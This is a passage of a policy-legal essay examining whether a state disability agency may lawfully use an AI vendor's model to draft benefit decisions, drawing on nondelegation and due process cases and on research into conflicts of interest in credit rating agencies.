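The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, had upheld the same provisions in December 2025. It relied on the FTC's power to decide every appealed penalty afresh, and on the possibility that the FTC could use its new power over the rules to require the Authority to ask permission before acting. Duncan replied that Congress had divided the enforcement work in the statute, and that an agency cannot change that division by regulation.

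Part of the disagreement is about how much the challengers should have to prove. They asked the courts to strike down the law as written, which meant showing that no application of it could be valid. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, the government's filing to the Supreme Court, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) offered an application that they thought plainly valid. The Authority penalizes a jockey for using the riding crop too often, based on a race video, and an FTC judge then watches the same video and decides afresh. They argued that the Authority has, in effect, only made a recommendation. This is a good example, but the argument holds only if the jockey appeals and somebody suspends the penalty in the meantime.

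In August 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case and to hold the Sixth Circuit one until it had decided the first. The petitions from both circuits were pending on September 8, the date of the Congressional Research Service's briefing.

An agency can avoid this dispute by requiring an examiner to sign a model's refusals before they take effect, an arrangement that resembles the phone fund. If refusals take effect at once and an examiner looks only when a claimant appeals, as with Michigan's fraud findings, the arrangement resembles the one the Fifth Circuit rejected. Any deadline also needs to leave time for review. The Supreme Court could accept the FCC's 14-day rule because the FCC had already had the figures for weeks and could revise them before the 14 days began. An agency with a backlog might be tempted to make any unread draft final after two weeks,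 but that would copy the FCC's deadline without the review that preceded it.

### Whether the doctrine exists

The analysis above assumes a single private nondelegation doctrine. Volokh (2023), in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, argued that none exists and that judges have conflated several rules that exist for different reasons.

One of these rules requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle", meaning enough guidance to keep the recipient's discretion within bounds, whoever receives the power. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the President, a court or a department head to appoint anyone who holds significant federal power. The Due Process Clauses forbid government to take away someone's liberty or property by unfair means, which includes letting a person with money at stake decide. Volokh argues that none of these rules depends on whether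 the recipient is private. A blanket ban on private delegates would also threaten arrangements that few people object to, such as building laws that adopt an industry's electrical code, or ministers who conduct weddings.

Past decisions give this view some support. A Harvard Law Review comment titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research* counts only two times the Supreme Court has struck down a statute on nondelegation grounds, both in 1935. Leaving out *Carter Coal* fits Volokh's reading of that case as a due process decision about firms regulating their competitors. In the 2025 decision, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately to doubt that the doctrine is an independent rule. The majority still applied the test, so lower courts must too, and an official cannot safely ignore it.

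Volokh is most useful on how to fix a flawed delegation. The legislature can narrow the delegate's discretion if it is too broad, and the government can change the delegate's pay if that is the problem. A court that objects only because the delegate is private doesn't identify anything to fix. Volokh also filed a brief supporting a different challenge to the horseracing Authority, which argued that its directors had not been properly appointed. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026) takes the same position on private bodies that hold government power. The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument because the government neither created the Authority nor chooses its directors. An AI vendor is even less a part of the government, so this challenge looks unpromising against a claims office.

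Volokh's distinctions determine which law applies to the disability agency. Because it is a state agency, due process and its own state's constitution bind it, but the rules about what Congress may delegate and who may hold federal office do not. *Consumers' Research* is therefore a guide to how judges think about private advice, but it does not settle whether the agency's plan is legal.

### A delegate with something to gain

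Due process rules about self-interest are older than the coal cases, and they apply to public officials too. In 1927 the Supreme Court threw out a conviction by an Ohio village mayor who sat as judge and collected $12 in costs that he would not have received for an acquittal.

The Court applied the same reasoning to private decision-makers in a case much closer to a disability office. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, let private insurance companies run hearings on disputed doctors' bills, and many claims had no further appeal. The Court upheld this in *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982) because the insurers paid claims with federal money, so they had nothing to gain from approving or refusing one.

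Courts want evidence of an actual conflicting stake. The racehorse owners argued in the Fifth Circuit that members of the Authority's board and committees had interests opposed to theirs. The court rejected this argument because the owners had offered little more at trial than the members' biographies, and the statute already barred people with a financial interest in the horses from the board.

A vendor that charges the disability agency a flat fee per file is in roughly the position of the Medicare insurers. If the fee is instead a share of the money saved through refusals, the vendor is in the mayor's position, and the agency would probably lose if a claimant sued. Some interests fall between these two, such as a vendor's hope that an agency with a tight budget will renew the contract. Judges have seldom treated such an indirect interest as disqualifying, though it may still affect the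 drafts.

### State courts and changing references

Some state courts have been much less relaxed than the Supreme Court. In the 1990s the Texas legislature let a private foundation run by cotton growers organize the eradication of the boll weevil, a beetle that eats cotton, and charge other growers for it. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997) the Texas Supreme Court struck the arrangement down. It reasoned that handing power to private parties deserves closer scrutiny than handing it to an agency, and it set out eight things for a judge to weigh:

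- whether a public body meaningfully reviews what the private one does
- whether the people affected have a voice in its decisions
- whether it only makes general rules or also applies the law to individuals
- whether it has a financial or personal interest that conflicts with the public task
- whether it can define crimes or impose criminal penalties
- whether the power is narrow in duration, extent and subject
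- whether it has special qualifications for the task
- whether the legislature has given it enough guidance

The first item includes the word "meaningful," which the federal test lacks. An official's effortless signature is a form of approval, but it would be hard to call it meaningful review. The third item is also a problem for a disability agency, because recommending an outcome for one named person comes very close to applying the law to an individual. The agency would do better on the fifth item, since the vendor punishes nobody, and on the last if the statute defines disability in detail.

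Pennsylvania's highest court dealt with a different weakness in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017). State law told doctors to measure an injured worker's impairment using "the most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association. Workers who scored below 50% moved into a category in which payments stopped after 500 weeks. The guide was in its fourth edition when the legislature passed the law in 1996, and in its sixth when a doctor assessed Mary Ann Protz's knee injury and put her impairment at 10%. The court struck the provision down because the association could change the formula for public benefits whenever it liked, with no instructions from the legislature and no public official checking the result.

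The following year Pennsylvania's legislature wrote the sixth edition into the law by name. Legislators can read a named edition before they adopt it, unlike future editions, which nobody has written yet. Volokh makes the same distinction for federal law, where a reference to a changing text can raise the question of how much power Congress has delegated. In 2021 the Kansas Supreme Court upheld a similar law on different grounds, treating the medical guide as a starting point that other medical evidence could overcome.

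The agency's plan has the same problem Pennsylvania had if its procedures refer to "the vendor's model" and the vendor periodically replaces that model. The agency can fix this by naming a version and having an official decide whether to adopt the next one. The drawback is that an old version keeps faults the vendor has since repaired. Pennsylvania's workers face the same trade-off, because the edition named in their law will not reflect medical advances until the legislature acts.

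### How a rating-based rule would have fared

Rating-based rules were an extreme case of changing references. An agency could change a bond's grade at any time, and the legal treatment of everyone who held the bond changed with it. A fixed list of ratings would have been useless, because a rating has to change with the borrower's finances. But regulators could have fixed the method by recognizing only ratings made under criteria that an official had reviewed. They did not, so an agency that loosened its method for mortgage securities also loosened the capital rules.

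The Missouri Bankers Association complained of delegation in the same year that the Supreme Court decided *Carter Coal*. The bankers had a decent argument under the subordination test. No federal official approved a rating before it took legal effect, and no commission could reject or modify the rating agencies' grades. The Comptroller replied that bank directors remained responsible for what they bought, but this did not answer the objection, because bank directors are private parties too. The regulators of 2001 had a stronger legal position because they had kept the power to change a risk weight case by case.

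The government could reasonably have replied that the rating agencies were not exercising public power, because they published opinions for their own customers and regulators merely attached consequences to them. Regulators do the same with privately written building codes. A modern dispute over private experts was resolved roughly along those lines. Under federal rules, state contracts with health insurers qualified for Medicaid money only if an actuary, following a private board's standards, certified that the payments were sound. Texas and other states argued that this delegated power to the actuaries, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against the states in 2021. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, though Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two other justices, wrote that the Court should clarify the doctrine at some point.

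A lawsuit would probably not have prevented the 2008 financial crisis. The natural plaintiff is someone who lost a legal right because of a private judgment, such as a bank barred from buying a bond with a low rating. But the ratings that did the damage were too high. They allowed sellers to sell their bonds and banks to hold less capital, so those who benefited had no reason to sue. Congress, rather than a court, ordered federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules in 2010.

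The same gap will exist in the claims office. People whose claims the model wrongly denies have a reason to sue and perhaps a lawyer willing to help. If the model is too generous with some class of claims, each of the state's taxpayers loses too little to sue over, so the agency will have to find those errors itself.

### How European courts treat advice that settles the matter

European judges have looked harder at what happens in practice. In *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged its bill for a fund that subsidized imported scrap metal. The High Authority, which governed the coal and steel community that later grew into the European Union, had left two private bodies in Brussels to run the fund and work out what each steelmaker owed. The Court of Justice, the EU's top court, annulled the bill.

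The judges held that a public body may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that others can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate's choices then replace its own and responsibility shifts to the delegate. The judges also objected that the private bodies had escaped duties the High Authority would have owed, including the duty to give reasons. The High Authority had admitted that it adopted the Brussels figures unchanged. In the American phone fund case, that would have counted as freely given approval, but in *Meroni* it was one of the reasons the scheme failed.

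The court has since softened the rule for the EU's own agencies. In 2014 it let the European securities regulator keep an emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall), because the legislation set detailed conditions for using it. Whether the delegate makes choices or only carries them out is still the right question to ask about a model. A model that checks whether a file contains a signed medical report is carrying out a choice already made, while one that picks one doctor's account over another's is making a choice itself.

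The case closest to AI concerns SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, which sells scores that predict whether a person will repay. A bank refused someone a loan after seeing a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score had been reached, SCHUFA cited trade secrets and gave only general information. It also argued that the bank had made the decision, not SCHUFA. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person, but a bank employee had been involved in this one.

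In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried that without this ruling applicants would be unable to get an explanation from anyone, since the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the firm that calculated it would not count as having made a decision. The ruling still allows such scores if, for example, a statute authorizes them and the person can obtain human review and contest the outcome.

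An AI vendor would make the same defense as SCHUFA, and it would probably succeed under *Consumers' Research*. The European ruling also has a weakness, because the judges did not define "strongly." An examiner who departs from 2% of drafts is presumably drawing strongly on them, but it is unclear whether one who departs from 15% is.

### Arkansas and the duty to give reasons

Americans who have challenged government software have had more success with procedural arguments than with arguments about delegation. The best-known case began in Arkansas, where the state pays for aides to help people with disabilities at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited and used judgment to set the weekly hours. The state then switched to an algorithm, developed by outside researchers, that sorted people into tiers based on a long questionnaire. Each tier came with a number of hours, which the nurse could no longer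 change.

Many people lost a large part of their care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The state's nurses could not say why. The litigation uncovered mistakes in the software, including in how it handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. The researchers had designed the method and a contractor had built the program, but the state officials responsible for both had not noticed either error.

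Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017. In 2018 a trial judge, applying ordinary administrative law, barred the state from using it. Arkansas has to give the public notice of a new rule and a chance to comment, and the state had not made clear in its notice that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. The plaintiffs did not have to show that the state had delegated anything to a private party.

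Teachers in Houston got a similar result over scores that the school district used in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS, a software company, calculated the scores from pupils' test results and treated its method as a trade secret. The district did not check the calculations. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, because a teacher facing dismissal could not find out whether the score was right. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not verify.

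Not every such challenge succeeds. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a risk score calculated by a private company's secret method in sentencing, provided that the score was not the deciding factor and came with written warnings about its limits. The ruling relies on the same distinction between deciding and advising, but here the distinction depends on the judge's own account of how much the score mattered.

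The duty to give reasons in benefit cases goes back to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that officials must hold a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments, and must state the reasons for their decision and the evidence they relied on. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed officials to stop disability payments before holding the full hearing. It said that the procedure a person is owed depends on what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. The Court thought errors were unlikely in disability cases because the decisions rested on routine medical reports. Lower courts have mostly extended these protections to new applicants.

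A language model changes the second part of that calculation. If a model consistently tends to discount one kind of evidence, such as pain that does not show up on a scan, the risk of error is no longer low for claimants with such evidence, and the agency will not see this in its own records of past accuracy.

The model also makes reasons easy to produce, which may be the larger difficulty. The nurses in Arkansas had a number and no explanation, so everyone could see that something was missing. A language model's draft comes with two pages of fluent explanation, which may or may not describe what produced the recommendation. US federal courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, and states often follow a similar rule. An examiner who signs a draft adopts its reasons. If the examiner would have given different reasons, or had none, the claimant will have to argue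 the appeal against reasons that nobody held.

### The disability agency's answers

The cases come down to five questions, which an official could put to any plan of this kind.

| Question | Cases behind it | The disability agency's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the private party decide or advise? | *Consumers' Research*, SCHUFA | It advises on paper and settles about a tenth of claims in practice |
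| Can the agency reject the result before it takes effect? | *Sunshine Anthracite*, the horseracing rulings | Yes, if an examiner must sign first and no deadline approves unread drafts |
| Does the private party gain from one answer? | *Carter Coal*, *Schweiker v. McClure* | Not directly, if the fee is the same for approvals and refusals |
| Does the rule adopt a fixed version, or whatever the firm issues later? | *Protz* | Whatever comes later, unless the agency names a version |
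| Can an official explain a refusal from the evidence? | *Goldberg*, Arkansas, Houston | Only if the examiner has read the evidence |

The plan easily passes the federal test, taken alone, because the vendor's model recommends and an examiner approves. If examiners change 2% of drafts, as they did in the trial, all 100,000 decisions will still carry an official's signature, including the 10,000 or so that would have gone the other way if the examiner had never seen the draft. The constitutional answer would be the same if examiners changed no drafts, since the test does not depend on how freely they approve. The agency therefore cannot learn who is deciding its claims from a finding that the plan is lawful.

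A claimant's lawyer could try to argue that the phone fund is different. The FCC approves one percentage a quarter and has weeks to look at the figures, whereas an examiner with 20 claims a day has 24 minutes for each. The company behind the phone fund mostly adds up numbers and must ask the FCC about anything the rules leave open, but a language model fills the gaps itself. The lawyer could also cite the opinion, in which, according to Duncan, the Supreme Court stressed that the company's projections have no "legal (or, indeed, practical) effect" until the FCC decides that they should. A draft on an examiner's screen has a practical effect as soon as the examiner reads it, as the agency's own trial would show.

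These arguments are respectable but would probably fail in a federal court today. The sentence about freely given approval is broad, and a judge might well see the model as office equipment, like a spreadsheet, rather than as a delegate. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because two vendors' models may give different answers about whom to believe, while two spreadsheet programs will get the same total for a column. But judges would have to be willing to look into how software works to see the difference, and the Arkansas and Houston plaintiffs got further by asking for notice and a way to check.

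The agency should therefore hold itself to the stricter standards, Texas's meaningful review and the European question about how heavily officials rely on the output, even if no court would require it. Before starting, it would publish the change as a proposed rule, state that a model will draft the recommendations, and take comments. It would name the model version and tell claimants that a model had drafted the decision. Where the medical evidence conflicts, the examiner would write a few sentences on which doctor to believe, and why, before opening the draft. If that takes ten minutes per file and a third of the files contain such a conflict, it would take about 5,600 hours a year, roughly the working time of three examiners.

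## Finding out who gains from a slanted judgment

Rating agencies gained from generous grades even if nobody offered a bribe, and even though they charged no more for an AAA than for a BBB. They collected the full fee only if the seller went ahead with the bond, and a seller who disliked the grade could pay a small charge to cancel and try another agency. A vendor that earned the same fee for a refusal as for an approval could also have a stake in the disability agency's decisions, though a court would probably accept that it had none.

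Bond buyers would normally have stopped trusting an agency that graded too generously, but under rating-based rules they gained from generous grades too. The seller, the buyer and the agency then all preferred an inflated grade. The people who would eventually pay for it, such as depositors and taxpayers, had no part in the deal.

### The point at which checking stops paying

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) models this bargain mathematically. The model has companies that want to borrow, investors who compete to lend to them, and one rating agency. Each company knows whether its project is good or bad, but investors don't. Because the average project loses money, investors won't lend without more information.

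The agency sets its fee and decides how much to spend on research and whether to publish what it finds. With no research, its judgment is no better than a coin toss, and more spending makes it more accurate. It collects fees only from companies that manage to borrow, which are the ones it rates A.

Suppose 100 companies need $100,000 each, and 70 of them are good. Each promises to repay $125,000, which 88% of the good companies and 52% of the bad ones will manage. Investors can therefore expect $110,000 back from a good company and $65,000 from a bad one. The agency can take as its fee whatever they expect above $100,000, so each good company it rates A adds $10,000 to its income and each bad one it rates A subtracts $35,000. The proportions come from a chart by Opp and colleagues.

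Now add a rating-based rule that makes an A-rated bond worth something extra to its buyer, whatever its risk. The agency can charge for this benefit too, which leaves it comparing two ways of doing business:

profit from honest ratings = good companies rated A × ($10,000 + benefit) − bad companies rated A × ($35,000 − benefit) − cost of research

profit from rating everyone A = 70 × ($10,000 + benefit) − 30 × ($35,000 − benefit)

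| Benefit of an A rating to the buyer | Profit from honest ratings | Profit from rating everyone A |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16,000 | Loss of $350,000 |
| $8,000 | $493,000 | $450,000 |
| $10,000 | $614,000 | $650,000 |

When the benefit exceeds about $9,100, the agency does no research and gives every company an A. Investors know this, so they value the average bond at $96,500. The rule adds $10,000, so they pay $106,500, of which the agency keeps $6,500. The agency still loses $25,000 in potential fees for each bad company, but finding the bad ones takes expensive research, which would also turn away some good companies by mistake.

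The agency switches abruptly from checking companies to giving them all an A. If it is profitable to give an A to one company that failed the check, it is profitable to give an A to all of them, and then the check is a waste of money. Just below the switching point, the agency can be more careful than it would be without the rule. In the example, its judgments are right 72% of the time with no benefit and 76% of the time with a benefit of $8,000, because most of the companies are good and better research finds more of them. A regulator who tracked accuracy would have seen it improve until the agency stopped checking.

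If research costs twice as much, the switching point falls to about $6,000. This could explain why agencies were careful with ordinary company bonds, which they had studied for decades, but careless with CDOs, even though the rules rewarded an AAA equally for both.

Without the rule, honest rating is the agency's best policy even though the sellers pay for the ratings. Opp and colleagues concluded that issuer-pays can work well on its own, because investors can count the defaults in each grade and stop paying more for securities rated A by an agency that cheats. Above the switching point, that threat has no effect because investors already don't rely on the grades. Only a regulator who might withdraw the agency's official recognition could still make it do research.

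The conclusion assumes that investors understand the incentives behind the grades. In other economists' models, some buyers take grades at face value, and the sellers' payments do harm even when regulation plays no part. Opp and colleagues objected that trusting buyers cannot explain why about 60% of CDOs by value were rated AAA, compared with only 1% of company bonds. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a CDO's lower layers did justify some of its AAA grades. Their own model also fits the facts poorly, since it predicts that grades above the switching point will contain no information. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a defense of issuer-pays, higher grades still went with fewer defaults over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs.

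### Two changes a year apart

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, but Standard and Poor's waited until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap to measure how issuer payment affects ratings. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. After Standard and Poor's switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

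The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save the seller of a typical bond $51,000 a year in interest. Grades rose only for bonds whose sellers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better grade. Because Moody's graded the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the rise.

Higher grades are not always less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that once sellers paid them, agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those still charging investors. The proposed reason is that a company under contract shares private information with its rating agency. Grades could have become both higher and more accurate if Standard and Poor's had been too strict before 1974. The rise was concentrated among the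 more valuable customers, which does look like a conflict of interest, but those companies may also have the most to tell an analyst.

In *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (2014), Behr, Kisgen and Taillard tested whether Moody's became less careful after the SEC introduced its "nationally recognized" label in June 1975. They took the grades that company bonds held at the end of May 1975 and the grades Moody's gave new bonds between July 1975 and December 1978, then counted defaults in both groups through 1987. If Moody's had kept its standards, a bond graded Baa (Moody's equivalent of BBB) should have been equally risky in either group.

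The default rate was 4.28 percentage points higher for newer bonds than for older ones, whose overall rate was 2.18%. The gap was somewhat smaller but still clear when Behr and colleagues compared bonds with the same grade. It was larger for small companies, whose defaults would do less damage to Moody's reputation. Bonds just above the line between Baa and Ba, where many rules changed, also fared worse. According to the published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, Moody's was 19% more likely to downgrade a newer Baa company across that line.

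The design deals with several rival explanations. It uses only Moody's grades, so the change in how Standard and Poor's charged cannot have caused the gap directly. Both groups went through the recession of 1981 and 1982, and tests with false dates found no similar gap. One weakness is that the older group included bonds that had already survived for years, which may have made its record look unusually good. The grades still ranked bonds correctly, with Baa bonds defaulting more often than A bonds. Moody's had apparently become more lenient, but its grades were still informative, which suggests that the model of Opp and colleagues exaggerates what happens in an ordinary market.

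### How CDO grades departed from the agencies' own models

The evidence about CDOs is more direct, because researchers could compare the grades an agency published with what its own software recommended. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009) uses one large agency's records for 916 CDOs sold between 1997 and 2007. The agency's model calculated how much of each deal could be rated AAA. A simple simulation that the two economists wrote gave similar results, so the model was fairly conventional.

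The agency then departed from the model. In 84% of its adjustments, it made the AAA layer larger than the model allowed, and the average increase was 12.1% of the deal. The increases were greatest in the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA layers. There the model allowed 42.6% and the agency gave 69.4%. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest layers, the agency added almost nothing.

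An analyst can have good reasons to overrule a model, such as the manager's experience or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang found that these did not explain the pattern. The deals with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, the opposite of what we would expect if analysts had spotted hidden strengths.

Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007 about nine in ten of the AAA layers met only the agency's published standard for AA. Taking the two departures together, they concluded in the 2012 version of their paper that the average AAA layer had the protection of a BBB one. Under the 2001 bank rule, a BBB grade would have required banks to hold five times as much capital as a AAA grade.

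Sellers could have shopped for these grades by asking several agencies and using only the best grade. The public would then see too many high grades even if each agency were honest. Agencies could also have catered to sellers by loosening their standards to keep the business. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, looked for signs of each.

Across 2,790 CDOs, AAA layers graded by both Moody's and Standard and Poor's defaulted more often than those graded by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second opinion. If sellers had only been shopping around for the best grade, the layers with two AAA grades should have been safer, because they had passed two checks. Where both agencies rated a layer and at least one graded it AAA, they agreed on AAA for 96.3% of the money. Yet in 716 CDOs with detailed records from both, their estimates of how likely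 the loans were to default differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would move together differed by 57.2%.

The agencies narrowed the gap by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed an AAA layer 10% larger than Standard and Poor's did, Standard and Poor's adjusted its own upwards by about 7%. When Moody's was the stricter one, it adjusted its own by about 3.5%. Neither was supposed to consider the other's opinion, but the bankers spoke to both. After the deals went bad, the agencies tended to downgrade the bonds whose grades they had adjusted most, and the agency that had originally seen more risk downgraded further. Griffin and colleagues read this as evidence of catering. They noted that shopping and catering are hard to separate completely, because an agency has a reason to give way only if the seller can go elsewhere.

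More competition may therefore make ratings more slanted. Becker and Milbourn (2008), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied company bonds as Fitch grew into a serious third competitor. Grades from Moody's and Standard and Poor's went up, and they became less closely related to the yields investors demanded. A state that hopes competition will keep AI vendors honest should consider whether they would compete to give accurate judgments or favorable ones.

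### Emails and the agencies' defense

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published internal documents from Moody's and Standard and Poor's in 2010 and 2011. In an August 2004 email, a Standard and Poor's employee wrote that colleagues were meeting to discuss changing the criteria for CDOs because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals". In March 2005 another complained that having to "massage" the figures for risky loans to "preserve market share" had delayed a new mortgage model by months. In 2007 a UBS banker warned Standard and Poor's that the bank might use only Moody's and Fitch if its grades came out well below those of Moody's.

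Moody's faced the same pressure. Its revenue from rating mortgage securities and CDOs rose from about $61 million in 2002 to about $260 million in 2006. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a team there, told the government's commission of inquiry that he had been able to refuse only one especially questionable deal, whose banker then got two AAA ratings with another agency's help. Griffin and colleagues also quote Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, as saying that bankers readily threatened to drop an agency to win arguments.

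The agencies replied that they had misjudged the housing market along with everyone else. Deven Sharma, the president of Standard and Poor's, told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated what happened. He added that the SEC had examined the company and found no evidence that it had lowered its standards to please sellers. This defense deserves some weight. The SEC's staff went through more than two million emails and found a small number of embarrassing ones. In the most famous, an employee wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The agencies' customers also lost enormous sums on the same bonds.

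A shared mistake about house prices would explain why the models were wrong, but not why the agency in the 916-deal study allowed larger AAA portions than its model did, mainly where the model had been strict. In 2015 Standard and Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits from the federal government and a group of states. It acknowledged that the effect on its business with bond sellers had influenced when it updated its CDO model, though the settlement included no finding that it had broken the law. Commercial pressure and honest error about housing probably both did damage, with the pressure making it harder for anyone inside the agencies to correct the error.

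### Attempts to change who pays

The oldest proposal is to go back to charging investors for ratings. Egan-Jones, a small US agency that did so, won SEC recognition in 2007, and several groups of economists found its ratings more accurate than those of the large agencies. But investors will pay only for information that others lack. A rating used in public rules has to be public, or at least visible to the regulator, and then most investors can use it for free.

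Investors also have positions to protect, since a fund that owns a bond does not want it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes a study in which investor clients' positions biased participants' ratings. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better at noticing it.

Another proposal takes the choice of agency away from the seller. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a plan from Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker for a board to assign an agency to each new layered security. The seller would still pay, but could no longer reward a generous agency with its next deal. In the final law, Congress instead ordered the SEC to study the plan. The SEC reported in December 2012 and never set up the board. Critics had asked how a board would know which agencies were good before the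 bonds had time to default, and whether weak agencies would survive on assigned work. Those worries are fair, but assigning work at random would still have removed the threat that Kolchinsky and Witt described.

Regulators have made more use of disclosure. Since 2010 the SEC has required the seller of a layered security to give other agencies the same data it gives the agency it hires, so that they can publish competing grades. Few have done so, because nobody pays them for the work. Some economists have argued that investors could detect ratings shopping if sellers had to reveal every agency they had approached. That would not have helped much with CDOs, since the agencies agreed on AAA almost every time. Griffin and colleagues wanted agencies to publish their assumptions, data, fees and especially any departure from their models. That would have exposed the adjustments before the securities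 defaulted.

Economists also disagree about whether to change the payments to rating agencies or the rules that rely on their ratings. Congress chose to change the rules in 2010, as the model of Opp and colleagues would recommend. Efing (2013) used a different model and found that society does best if regulators keep ratings in their capital rules and discipline the agencies. State insurance regulators kept the ratings, and since 2018 they have found it hard to discipline the agencies.

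### When the buyer pays for a generous grade

The 2010 law did not apply to the states, so credit ratings still determine how much capital an insurance company needs. An insurer can satisfy the rule with a private letter rating, which the agency shows only to whoever paid for it. Insurers say they use these ratings to protect confidential information about borrowers. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tests that explanation.

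In 2017 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, proposed replacing its six bond classes with a 20-step scale. The new scale raised capital requirements much more for some insurers than for others. The insurers facing larger increases used private ratings more, which a desire for confidentiality would not explain. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025, or about 8% of the assets that back their ordinary policies.

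Drexler and Polacek then compared private and public ratings of the same grade. Privately rated bonds in the safer grades were 1.3% more likely to default, equivalent to ratings inflated by about three notches. Insurers also earned an extra 1.26 percentage points of yield on new private purchases. Part of this compensated them for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so the yields alone would overstate the inflation.

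This finding matters for any public body that buys its own advice, because the ratings are too high even though investors pay for them. In earlier studies, investor-paid agencies had been stricter than the others, but their customers then mostly wanted to know the risk. Once a rule rewards customers for high ratings, they want high ratings too, as sellers did.

In a 2024 report, the NAIC compared the private grades of 109 securities that had moved to private ratings in 2023 with the grades from its own valuation office. According to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, nearly all the private grades were higher, by 2.74 notches on average. The gap was about three notches at small agencies and about two at large ones, and in 17 cases it moved a security out of the speculative class. These securities are a poor sample of all private ratings, because an insurer is most likely to switch when it expects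 a better grade. The NAIC withdrew the report in May 2025 because of limited data and possible misinterpretation, according to the trade publication CeFPro Connect, which adds that the US Treasury was planning to question state regulators about insurers' private loans.

In 2026, a Columbia Business School paper put privately rated holdings at $481 billion, or 12.2% of insurers' bonds. It found that insurers wrote down these bonds more often than publicly rated bonds in the same class, but that agencies downgraded them less often. In June, the rebuttal *Private Credit* (2026) dismissed the paper's concerns as "much ado about nothing". In September, the NAIC defended its supervision of private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, as reported in Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026).

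Meanwhile the regulators gave themselves a power to challenge individual ratings. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, described the procedure for the NAIC:

1. A regulator or a member of the valuation office's staff flags a rating that looks unreasonable, and a committee of experts in the office decides whether to open a review.
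2. Insurers that hold the security have 45 days to send information, with a possible extension of another 45.
3. The office analyzes the security, discusses it with the insurer and assigns its own grade.
4. If the two grades differ by at least three notches, the office can ask a panel of state regulators to remove the rating.
5. The insurer and the rating agency present their case, and the panel votes in private.
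6. If the panel removes the rating, the insurer may use another agency's rating if it has one. Otherwise the office's grade applies.

This improves on the practice of 2001, when regulators could overrule a rating but had no routine for finding the bad ones. But an agency that inflated every grade by two notches would never fail the test, and an insurer with a second generous rating can fall back on it. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use the power only in the most egregious cases. They also acknowledge that the NAIC has accepted any agency that the SEC recognizes, without vetting it.

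Even the starting date of the process caused confusion. Drexler and Polacek give January 1, 2026. Lucas (2026), in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*, gives the same date and describes the regulators' concern about debt that pays for data centers. The rating firm KBRA (2026) wrote in June that regulators had delayed the process. By August 13 it was operational, according to the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026). At the same meetings, the regulators sent back for revision a draft system for vetting the agencies themselves.

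### Who gains when a vendor tunes a public model

The disability agency is closer to the insurers than to the bond buyers of 2006. It pays for the judgment, uses it, and gains from a slant toward refusal, because each refusal saves the state money. Suppose an approved claim costs the state $12,000 a year and the vendor charges $20 a file for 100,000 files a year, or $2 million. A model that wrongly refused one additional claimant in a hundred would save the state $12 million in its first year, six times the vendor's fee. This could happen without any official intending it, because a manager who sees spending fall after the launch has little reason to ask why.

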